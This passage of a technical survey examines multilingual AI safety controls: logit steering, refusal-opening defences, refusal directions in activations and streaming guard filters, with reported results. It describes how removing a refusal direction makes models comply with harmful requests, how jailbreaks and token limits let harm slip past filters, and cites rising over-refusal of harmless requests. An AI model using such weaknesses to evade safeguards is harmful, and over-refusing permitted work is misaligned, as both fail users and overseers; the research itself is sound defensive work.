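[p⁺(a) / p⁻(a)] × [p⁺(b | a) / p⁻(b | a)] × [p⁺(c | a, b) / p⁻(c | a, b)] = p⁺(abc) / p⁻(abc)

If the expert assigns an insult a much lower probability than the anti-expert does, the two models must differ on at least one of its tokens. When the first token doesn't distinguish the insult from other words, the whole difference comes from the later tokens.

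The program rescales the probabilities at every step, so the outcome isn't exactly the same. In the following example, α is 1, and an insult and a harmless word either have a token each or share their first token:

| | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Steered, one token each | Steered, shared first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Harmless word | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.148 | 0.115 |
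| All other text | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.833 | 0.871 |

The shared first token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.13 because the anti-expert assigns it a higher probability than the expert does. At the second step, the insult's share of the remaining probability falls from a half to a ninth. Splitting the words makes the insult slightly less likely here, but it also makes the harmless word less likely. Masking the first token of a banned word also suppresses harmless words that start with that token, and does so much more strongly.

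The way DExperts samples could make delay more harmful. Before adding the experts' logits, it keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, just enough for their probabilities to total at least 0.9. This prevents the experts from introducing tokens that make no sense in context. But if the base model has written the first part of an insult and gives the token that completes it a probability of 0.92, only that token is kept, and the model will choose it whatever the experts' logits are. The multilingual test used the same cut-off.

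Splitting words into more tokens creates more of these nearly forced steps. Most should be harmless, because all three models often give the same word ending a probability near 1, which makes the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's close to 1 as well. The cut-off matters only when the base model gives a toxic ending nearly all the probability and the expert does not.

The small models also have to learn the token sequences. An expert trained on a few thousand Hindi comments may not connect three fragments with an insult as reliably as it connects a single token. The ratio for the whole word would then be wrong, and no later step could correct it. Fragmentation and scarce data would make each other worse, and this interaction is harder to test than either effect alone.

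### Multilingual tests since 2024

No later study seems to have tested logit steering as a safety control in several languages. The survey by Dan and colleagues covers steering during generation but describes no newer multilingual test of experts and anti-experts. It includes uneven tokenization as one reason experts are less reliable, without giving a measurement, and identifies the shortage of data for building experts as a central bottleneck. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 studies selected from about 1,500 papers. The methods it describes change the training data, the training objective or the model's internals, and none steers with a second model's logits.

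Two studies from 2024 applied similar arithmetic to other tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Apollo*, used a small medical model to steer Qwen-7B on exam questions. Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points in French, 1.9 in Chinese and 1.4 in Arabic, stayed the same in Hindi and fell by 1.9 in English. The answers were single letters from A to D, so the results give little evidence of how the method handles words that take several tokens.

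*Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines DoLa, a method that subtracts logits computed from a model's own early layers. In English, this can remove mistakes that the early layers would make. In other languages, the early layers mostly predict English tokens, so the subtraction gives little useful contrast. On school mathematics problems in 11 languages, DoLa lowered the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 38.5% to 37.9%. Accuracy rose to 42.7% when the researchers instead computed the subtracted logits by skipping a few lower layers and keeping the final ones, which convert the prediction into the target language.

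This suggests another reason steering for safety could fail outside English. An anti-expert that tends to predict English in the middle of a Hindi sentence would lower the logits of English tokens but barely affect Hindi insults. The anti-expert's weak Hindi would cause this failure even if every Hindi word were a single token.

### Steering across different vocabularies

DExperts adds and subtracts logits token by token, so all three models need the same vocabulary. If entry 500 is " school" in one model and a Thai letter in another, adding their logits for that entry makes no sense. Suitable pairs can be hard to find. Zhu and colleagues wanted a smaller companion model for each of five models and found one for only two.

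The shared-vocabulary requirement particularly disadvantages languages that the base model's tokenizer splits finely. Sarvam-30B's tokenizer produces fewer tokens for Hindi and Santali, but a developer couldn't use a model with that tokenizer as an expert in either language for Llama or Qwen. The expert has to use the base model's vocabulary, so it splits text just as finely.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) remove this requirement with ALIGNBEAM, a method for models that have lost their safety training through fine-tuning, for example on medical or financial text. A small model with intact safety training, called the anchor, helps write the beginning of each answer. Unlike DExperts, ALIGNBEAM has no anti-expert and mixes probabilities instead of subtracting logits.

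At each of these early steps, the program takes the anchor's 50 most likely tokens, decodes each one to text and encodes that text with the other model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, its new score is

α · p(anchor) + (1 − α) · p(model)

with α normally set to 0.5. For example, if the anchor gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.02, the score is 0.31. The program then rescales the scores. Tokens that match none of the anchor's 50 get no probability at that step.

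When the models came from different families, about 12% of the anchor's tokens split into several tokens under the other model's tokenizer. The default rule drops these tokens. An alternative rule keeps only the first piece of each. This rule still steered the models towards safe answers but rarely produced standard refusal phrases.

After six tokens, or 20 for a mathematics model, the fine-tuned model continues alone. By default, the program generates three answers with different beginnings, and another small model judges which is safest. This takes about five times as long as ordinary generation, or twice as long with a single beginning and no judge.

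The tests covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of which had a different vocabulary from the anchor, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows the average percentage of harmful prompts that the models refused:

| Test set | Without ALIGNBEAM | With ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 38.1 | 91.5 |
| HarmBench (standard) | 25.9 | 76.4 |
| Sorry-Bench | 27.4 | 59.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 19.5 | 21.0 |

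WildJailbreak contains longer prompts that disguise the harmful request, and a few safe tokens at the start made little difference there. The models also refused more harmless requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, refusals on XSTest, a test for excessive caution, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. Accuracy on mathematics and medical questions fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Some of the improvement does not depend on the anchor's safety training, since picking the safest of three answers with an untrained anchor of the same size already produced refusal rates of roughly 25% to 52% on the harmful sets.

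All of these tests were in English, and Chawla and colleagues list multilingual evaluation as a next step. The test for refusals would need to change for other languages, because it counts an answer as a refusal if it contains one of about two dozen English phrases, such as "I cannot".

The conversion through text would probably also work less well in other scripts than in English, where the 12% rate comes from. If the anchor has a single token for a Hindi word that the fine-tuned model splits into three, the default rule drops that token. A Hindi refusal that begins with such a word could then become impossible to start. Keeping only the first of the three tokens would avoid this, but many unrelated words may begin with the same token.

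Tokens that hold part of a character are a more serious problem. A standard decoder turns the bytes E0 A4 alone into the replacement character �. Unless the program handles such tokens separately, it would encode � for the other model and, if that model has a single token for �, make � more likely instead of a Hindi letter. Combining the models byte by byte avoids converting tokens to text, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) reports steering Llama 3.1 8B this way with a small model from another family.

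## Refusal at the first output tokens and in internal activations

Steering only the first few tokens, as ALIGNBEAM does, can be enough because safety training itself acts mainly on the opening of an answer.

### How far into an answer safety training reaches

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. On 330 harmful English instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

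To find out where the two versions of a model differ, the researchers paired each instruction with a harmful answer from another model and gave it to both versions. At each position k, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions:

D(k) = Σ p_chat(v) · log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. Suppose the chat model assigns a probability of 0.96 to "I" as the first token, and the base model assigns it 0.10. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.05. If the two models assign probabilities of 0.70 and 0.65 to a later token, the divergence there is only about 0.006.

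The measured curves were high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

They also tested the reverse case by giving base models the beginning of a refusal. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers:

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
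|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A model can therefore become much safer by learning little more than how to begin its answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training doesn't require it to learn more. People who write example answers for training don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would write after a different opening.

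These curves measure position in tokens. In English, the first four tokens can hold a phrase such as "I cannot fulfill", but in Khmer text where each byte is a token, they hold only one letter and the first byte of the next. The curve would probably look different for such text, because there are often few plausible options for the later bytes of a letter, so both models would predict them similarly.

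### Deeper training and an explicit decision

Later work has looked for the cause in the mathematics of training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that an early token affects the prediction of every later one, so the parameters behind it receive corrections from many positions, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, gradient descent keeps the corrections concentrated on early positions throughout training, and predictions at late positions remain close to those of the base model.

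Different training data can change this. Qi and colleagues added examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, which increased the divergence at later positions and made the model harder to manipulate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures depth by how much safety training lowers the log probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Over positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with the paper's method. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model with the baseline method, and about 8,100 times less likely with the paper's method.

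*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the control at the start of the answer but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit decision. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply. The researchers built each training conversation from a request they knew to be harmful or harmless, so during reinforcement learning a program can check this word against a known label. The model earns the reward only if the word is right and the reply isn't empty.

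The tests used conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns. Averaged over five test sets, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Instructing the models to use the new format without training them raised the shares to only 66.3% and 71.8%. The trained models also refused more harmless requests on XSTest, where refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Training changed the models' predictions mostly in the assessment and decision, so its effect was still concentrated near the beginning of the output.

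A decision word helps in multilingual use because the program can look for the same English label whatever language the reply is in, so a developer wouldn't need to know how refusals begin in Thai or Khmer. The model would still have to recognize harmful requests in those languages, and Ma and colleagues used English benchmarks, which don't test this.

### Defences that promote a refusal opening

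Other defences leave the model's training as it is and change its first tokens during generation. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, first fine-tune a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of each answer, the program takes the tokens that both versions rank highly and gives each one the score

p + α(p′ − p)

where p is its probability in the original model, p′ is its probability in the fine-tuned copy, and α is 3. This resembles the logit arithmetic of DExperts, but uses probabilities.

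Suppose that, after an adversarial prompt, the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 as the first token and "I" a probability of 0.05, while the copy gives them 0.10 and 0.85. The score of "I" is 0.05 + 3 × 0.80 = 2.45, and the score of "Sure" is 0.80 − 3 × 0.70 = −1.30, so the program chooses "I". The original model continues alone from the third token onwards.

Xu and colleagues tested six kinds of adversarial prompt on Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023. Without the defence, 40% to 100% of answers contained no refusal phrase, depending on the kind of prompt. With it, 0% to 9% did. The defence slowed generation by 7% and barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. But in 31 of 250 answers, the model first refused and then complied, so an initial refusal doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer is safe.

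Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, control only the first token of each answer. They collect 72 refusals from a model and draw the first token of every new answer from the distribution of first tokens in those refusals. In all eight models they examined, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most common first token was "I", which began 86% to 100% of refusals. Because "I" can also begin a helpful answer, the method can use it for harmless requests too.

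With Qwen2.5 7B, the success rates of eight kinds of adversarial prompt fell from 4–96% to 0–38%, but the share of programming problems the model solved also fell, from 72.0% to 63.4%. On Llama 2, the rated quality of ordinary answers fell more as the forced opening got longer, by 1.5% with one token, 11.1% with two and 23.5% with four.

### Refusal openings in other languages

To use such a defence in another language, a developer has to know how the model's refusals begin and which tokens spell that beginning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, list the first tokens that distinguish refusals from other answers:

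| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I, As | I, It | I |
| German | Es, Ich | Ich | Ich |
| Chinese | 我 | 我, 很 | 我 |
| Thai | ขอ, ฉ | ฉัน | ฉ |
| Korean | 죄 | 죄 | 저 |
| Yoruba | Mo | Mi, Emi | I |

German *Ich* and Chinese 我 both mean "I" and could play the same role as the English token. Gemma has a single token for the Thai word ฉัน ("I"), but in the other two models the word's first token is only its first letter, ฉ, which begins many other words. Korean 죄 is the first syllable of 죄송합니다 ("I'm sorry"), but by itself it means "crime" or "sin", so forcing it at the start of an answer could lead to an apology or to a sentence about crime.

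Some refusal openings, when forced, can also restrict harmless answers more than "I" does. One of Gemma's Spanish refusals begins with *No puedo* ("I cannot"). Forcing the first token, *No*, would make the model answer many yes-or-no questions incorrectly.

The program would also need a separate list for each language, because drawing from a combined list could start a Korean answer in German. Some languages may have few refusals to learn from. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the harmful Yoruba requests, and its typical Yoruba refusal began with the English word "I".

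SafeDecoding doesn't need a list, but it has a similar problem because it acts only on the first two tokens. If a tokenizer splits Khmer into bytes, the first two tokens of almost any Khmer answer are E1 and 9E, whether it begins with a refusal or with help. The defence would end before the first letter was complete. A copy of the model trained only on English refusals might also push the answer into English.

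### Openings that end inside a token

An opening with the right words can still end partway through text that would normally be a single token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this the partial token problem in *Are you going to finish that?*. In their English example, a prompt ends with "natural language processin", and Llama 3.2 1B gives the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002. In the model's training text, " processing" was always one token, so the separate tokens " process" and "in" are evidence that the word isn't "processing".

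English users can avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space after it. This doesn't always work in Chinese, where tokens can cross word boundaries. In 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia entries, the share of word boundaries that fell inside a token ranged from 14.1% for Gemma to 24.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Llama 3's rate was almost the same as Hunyuan's, although Llama 3 has 4,301 Chinese tokens and Hunyuan has 45,131.

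The team asked Qwen3-32B to repeat a Chinese sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. The model continued correctly 93.9% of the time when that beginning ended at a token boundary, but only 15.4% of the time when it ended at a word boundary inside a token. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. A method that considers every token sequence compatible with the supplied text raised accuracy to 100% and added less than one model step per prompt on average.

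Chat models mostly avoid the problem because special markers separate the user's message from the answer. But a defence that inserts text at the start of the answer reintroduces it. Suppose a vocabulary has 我无法 ("I cannot") as one token, and a developer inserts only 我 ("I") to encourage a refusal. The model has rarely seen 我 followed by a separate 无法, so the insertion would make "cannot" less likely.

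The trigger-token method avoids this risk if it copies the first token from the same model's own refusals, and SafeDecoding chooses among tokens the model already ranks highly. The risk is greatest for openings that a developer types as text or takes from a model with a different vocabulary.

There are no published results outside English for SafeDecoding or the trigger-token method, and both recognize refusals by English phrases such as "I cannot". In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested two other defences in ten languages: a separate classifier and a prompt that asks the model to check itself. How well these worked varied with the language and the model.

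### A refusal direction shared across languages

A control that adds a vector to a model's internal activations doesn't have to name any output token. Wang and colleagues calculated a refusal direction for each language as

r = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests

The activations came from the markers between the user's request and the model's answer. These markers are the same tokens in every language, so the calculation uses matching positions however many tokens the request takes.

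The researchers translated English requests into 13 other languages and tested whether a direction from one language worked in the others. When they removed the English direction from the activations, compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every language and model. Removing directions from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect, with compliance usually near or above 90%.

Adding a direction made the models refuse more often. In Gemma 2 9B, the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages. It helped least in Yoruba, the language in which the model was least safe, where compliance fell from 58% to 28%. The experiment tested only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the model would also have refused.

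This approach still depends on output tokens in one way. The calculation gives a candidate direction for each layer and marker, and the researchers chose the one whose removal most reduced the score

log P(refusal tokens) − log P(all other tokens)

for the first position of the answer. The refusal tokens were those in the table above. For Thai in Llama, any word beginning with ฉ therefore counted towards refusal. A developer could avoid this weakness by choosing the direction in English, where the tokens are clearer, and using it in the other languages.

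### How well harmful and harmless requests separate

If the refusal direction is nearly the same everywhere, something else has to explain why models refuse less often in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly. They measured this with the silhouette score. For one request, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to requests of the same kind and b is the average distance to requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with the share of harmful requests it complied with:

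| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 |
| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 |

English has the clearest separation by silhouette score and the lowest compliance with harmful requests, but the other languages don't follow this pattern. German has the lowest score but is almost as safe as English, while Yoruba has the second-highest score but is by far the least safe. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's high score to its harmful requests forming a compact group, even though that group isn't well separated from the harmless requests. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal.

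Their plots support the explanation better than the scores do. Harmful requests that the model answered lay between the harmful and harmless groups, as expected if the model had only partly detected the harm. If so, a control that strengthens refusal only after the model detects harm would do little in the languages that most need it.

### The Assistant direction in 31 languages

Other safety-related directions vary more across languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied the direction that separates a model's normal behaviour as an assistant from its role-playing. They asked Qwen3-32B the same 50 questions in 31 languages, with and without instructions to play one of 30 roles, and subtracted the average activation for role-playing answers from the average for normal ones.

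The directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. It is close to 0 for two random directions because the activations have thousands of dimensions. Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate calculations of the English direction had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two of the Swahili direction had 0.886, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference between languages.

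Languages with more text on the web had directions that were longer and closer to English. Chinese was an exception, with the longest direction of all but a similarity to English of only 0.621. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese training may have given it a somewhat different assistant persona in that language.

These results don't contradict the findings on refusal, because the two studies measured different directions in different models. Wang and colleagues also included only one language in which the models largely failed to refuse, while Yoo and colleagues included nine languages with very little web text. Yoo and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of refusal. Stein and colleagues used English directions to increase refusals in several languages, but Oppong and colleagues found only a weak English refusal signal in four African languages.

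The differences between languages affected steering less than the cosines might suggest. Yoo and colleagues tested role-play prompts meant to bypass the model's safeguards in nine languages, including Swahili. Steering towards the assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and the English direction worked almost as well as each language's own. Steering away from the assistant increased harmful answers, and a language's own direction increased them by about two percentage points more than the English direction did.

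Thresholds transferred much less well. One control sets a minimum value along the Assistant direction and raises any activation that falls below it. With a minimum calibrated on English, the model's normal state met the minimum in English but fell below it in each of the other 30 languages. The control would therefore change ordinary answers in all 30, most strongly in those with the least web text.

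### Does fertility explain the differences?

Yoo and colleagues considered whether tokenization could cause these patterns. They average activations over all the tokens of an answer. If a tokenizer splits words into many pieces that mean little by themselves, the average could become weaker and point in a different direction. They measured fertility on the 50 questions as tokens per character, so that they could include the four languages written without spaces. They then used a regression to predict each property of the direction from fertility and the language's share of web pages together:

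| Property of the direction | Correlation with fertility alone | Coefficient for web share | Coefficient for fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.755 | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.544) |
| Similarity to English | −0.875 | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |

Once the regression included web share, fertility no longer predicted the length of the direction, but it still predicted similarity to English, with a coefficient almost as large as web share's.

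Tokens per character is a doubtful measure for Chinese, but the researchers got the same result with tokens per word in the 26 languages that use spaces, so Chinese alone can't explain the remaining association. The regression can't show that splitting words causes the difference. Web share is only a rough estimate of how much text in each language Qwen3 was trained on, and fertility may partly reflect the error in that estimate.

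Averaging over word fragments may change the Assistant direction. The refusal direction should be less sensitive to how words are split, because Wang and colleagues took their activations at markers that the tokenizer encodes identically in every language.

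## Filters that read text token by token

A streaming filter can stop a harmful answer partway through but, unlike the controls described so far, does not influence which tokens the model produces. A filter that needs the complete answer would either make the user wait or classify the text after the user had read it.

### A verdict after every token

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of filter that Alibaba's Qwen team built from its Qwen3 language models. Qwen3Guard Gen reads a complete prompt or answer and writes its verdict as text, while Qwen3Guard Stream gives a verdict after each token of an answer. Both come in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and support 119 languages and dialects. They label text as safe, unsafe or controversial. Text is controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or on the developer's policy.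 The filters treat such text as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

Stream adds two small classifiers to the final layer of Qwen3. One judges the user's prompt once, at the marker that ends it, and the other judges the answer at every token. If h is the final hidden state at a position, the classifier computes

x = LayerNorm(W₁h)

p = softmax(W₂x)

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and p contains the probabilities of the three labels. The hidden state depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens of the answer, so the verdict applies to the text so far. A token that holds a third of a Khmer letter can therefore still trigger a flag if it completes a harmful word.

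Stream flags an answer only when it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial, so that a single misclassified token does not stop the answer. In English, the second token usually adds a new word or a large part of one. If every byte is a token, the second may add only one more byte of a three-byte letter, so the two classifications rest on almost the same evidence. The rule would then prevent fewer false alarms, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

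### Finding the first harmful token

To train Stream, the team had to know where each harmful answer becomes harmful. People often disagree about the exact token, so the team generated the labels automatically. They cut each answer after every token, had several language models continue it, and used Gen to judge the results. A token passed this test if at least 85% of the continuations after it were unsafe or controversial. Because models can write harmful text after a harmless opening, a larger model then judged only the text up to and including that token. The first token to pass both tests became the boundary. That token and all later ones received the answer's label, and all earlier ones were labeled safe.

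Suppose 18 of 20 continuations after token 12 are harmful, but the text so far is a harmless introduction. Token 12 therefore fails the second test. If token 19 is the first to pass both tests, tokens 1 to 18 are safe and the rest are unsafe.

Such a label is a position in one tokenizer's sequence. With another tokenizer, the same point in the text has a different number and may fall inside a token. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) instead attach each label to the text before the cut. They also train the filter to forecast harm. Four models each write four continuations, and the filter learns to predict the average of the 16 harm scores. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75.

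These labels also worked for filters with other vocabularies. In a test on 813 harmful answers, two one-billion-parameter filters, based on Llama 3 and Gemma 3, missed 5.5% and 3.5% respectively.

### How late a flag comes

Those 813 answers come from Zhao and colleagues, who had people mark the first harmful sentence in each. Stream's first flag fell inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of the answers. Reasoning text was harder for Stream, which detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 outputs that included a model's reasoning.

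Kavumba and colleagues counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter Stream flagged 89.9% of the answers on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. Their own filter of the same size flagged 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%. The marked sentence came first in 91% of the answers, so the test includes few answers that turn harmful later. Neither team reports delay by language.

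To compare filters with different tokenizers, Kavumba and colleagues decoded each answer one Qwen token at a time and used the resulting pieces of text as a common scale. They skipped any step where the text ended partway through a character. This rarely matters in English, but it would remove many steps in a script that Qwen's tokenizer splits into bytes.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures delay in sentences, a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It argues that single tokens carry too little meaning, so token-level verdicts are unstable and cause frequent false alarms. Its results only partly support this. On all five test sets, Stream caught fewer harmful answers than Gen by the end of the first sentence, but it also flagged fewer harmless ones. On BeaverTails, an English set, Stream caught 64.6% with a false alarm rate of 10.8%, while Gen caught 72.0% with a false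 alarm rate of 14.0%.

Their own filter checks the text after every sentence and holds each sentence back until it has passed. It caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. The filter uses punctuation to detect where a sentence ends. Thai normally separates sentences with a space, so the same rule could treat a whole Thai paragraph as one sentence.

### Limits counted in tokens

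When a filter stops a response within 128 tokens, the amount of content the reader has already seen depends on the language. Qwen3Guard uses Qwen3's vocabulary, in which Nepali takes 4.42 times as many tokens as English. In a language that takes four times as many tokens as English, 128 tokens carry as much content as 32 English tokens, or about 26 English words, so a reader sees a quarter as much content as an English reader if the filter stops the response after 128 tokens.

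A filter may need to read a certain amount of content before it can recognize harm. If that content takes 40 tokens in English, the filter can flag it well within a 128-token limit. In a language with a tokenization premium of 4, the same content takes 160 tokens, so the filter can't flag it until after the limit.

A buffer has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues combined Stream with CARE, a program that goes back and steers the model towards a safer continuation when the filter flags the text. With a 40-token buffer, the share of safe answers from Qwen3-4B to adversarial prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. If the filter recognizes a harmful sentence only at its end, a 24-token English sentence is still entirely in the buffer. In a language with a premium of 4, the same sentence has 96 tokens, so the user has already seen the first 56.

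Fragmentation also increases the computation needed for repeated checks. To use Gen on a stream, Zhao and colleagues resent the whole answer so far after every 32 tokens. For an English answer of 384 tokens, Gen reads a total of 2,496 tokens over 12 checks. At a premium of 4, the answer has 1,536 tokens, and Gen reads 37,632 tokens over 48 checks, about 15 times as many. Stream reads each token only once, so its token count grows fourfold.

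Filters with a fixed input length read less content in languages whose text is split into more tokens. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for adversarial prompts that reads at most 512 tokens. In a language that needs four times as many tokens as English for the same text, 512 tokens hold only as much content as 128 English tokens. A harmful request near the end of a long prompt could therefore fall within the limit in English but beyond it in another language.

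### When the filter and the model split text differently

Stream can read a Qwen3 model's output tokens directly. To guard a model with another vocabulary, a program has to decode that model's tokens to text and re-encode the text with Qwen3's tokenizer. Nepali's premium is only 2.58 with Llama 3, so if both tokenizers produce about the same number of tokens for English, Stream has to process roughly 1.7 tokens for every Nepali token that Llama 3 generates.

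New text can also change tokens that the filter has already read. Suppose the model outputs " school" and then "s", while the filter's vocabulary has " schools" as one token. The program must either replace the earlier token and repeat part of the computation, or continue with a noncanonical token sequence that was rare in the filter's training data. If the model's token ends partway through a letter, the program must wait for the rest of the letter before it can pass on valid text.

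*PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) avoids a second tokenizer by using the hidden states of the guarded model itself. At each token, it combines the states hᵢ from several layers into

x = Σ gᵢhᵢ

where the weights gᵢ depend on the states at that position. Small classifiers then estimate the probability of each kind of harm. The guarded model's output stays the same, and the filter adds only 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time of Qwen3.5-122B. The disadvantage, as Kavumba and colleagues point out for filters of this type, is that each one works only with the model it was trained on.

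Token counts still matter in this design. One version of *PGuard* uses moving averages to retain information from earlier states. In an average with an effective length of λ tokens, a state k tokens back has the weight exp(−k/λ) relative to the newest one. If λ is 32, evidence from 20 English tokens ago has a relative weight of 0.54. In a language with a token premium of 4, the same evidence is 80 tokens back and has a relative weight of 0.08. The filter combines averages of several lengths, which should reduce this effect.

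### Streaming and whole-text verdicts by language

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score from 0 to 100. If P is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful and R is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows scores in strict mode for answers from PolyGuard, a multilingual safety test, along with each language's share of Gen's training data:

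| Language | Training share (%) | Gen 8B | Stream 8B | Gen 0.6B | Stream 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Chinese | 26.6 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 72.2 |
| Russian | 5.4 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 74.5 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 77.3 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| Arabic | 4.7 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 71.4 |
| Japanese | 4.8 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 67.8 |
| Korean | 9.9 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
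| Eight others (average) | – | 77.0 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 68.8 |

With 8 billion parameters, Stream scores one to two points lower than Gen in most of these languages and three to four points lower in Japanese and Korean. With 0.6 billion, it scores no lower than Gen in English but almost six points lower in Japanese and Korean. The 4-billion-parameter models are an exception to this pattern, because the gap is about the same in English (3.2 points) as in Korean (3.1).

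A shortage of safety data doesn't explain the Korean result, since Korean has the third-largest share of the training data. Word order may contribute, because Japanese and Korean put the verb, and usually the negation, at the end of a sentence, so its meaning can stay unclear for longer. Zhao and colleagues did not investigate this.

Reading only part of the text may not explain all of Stream's lower scores, either. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts for testing toxicity, the 8-billion-parameter Stream scored 80.0 in Chinese and Gen scored 90.6. Both read the whole prompt before judging it and use the same tokenizer, so the gap must come from their design or training. In Spanish, French and Italian, Stream scored slightly higher than Gen.

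### Guard models that fail outside English

Other guard models judge complete texts but lose far more accuracy between languages. These are their F1 scores on the RTP-LX prompts, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode:

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic | 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
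| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 78.1 | 53.4 | 34.9 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.8 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 74.6 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard Gen 8B | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

An F1 score of 17.3 means WildGuard misses most harmful Arabic prompts or raises many false alarms. If all its flags were correct, it would catch only about 9% of the harmful prompts.

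The differences are smaller for the PolyGuard answers:

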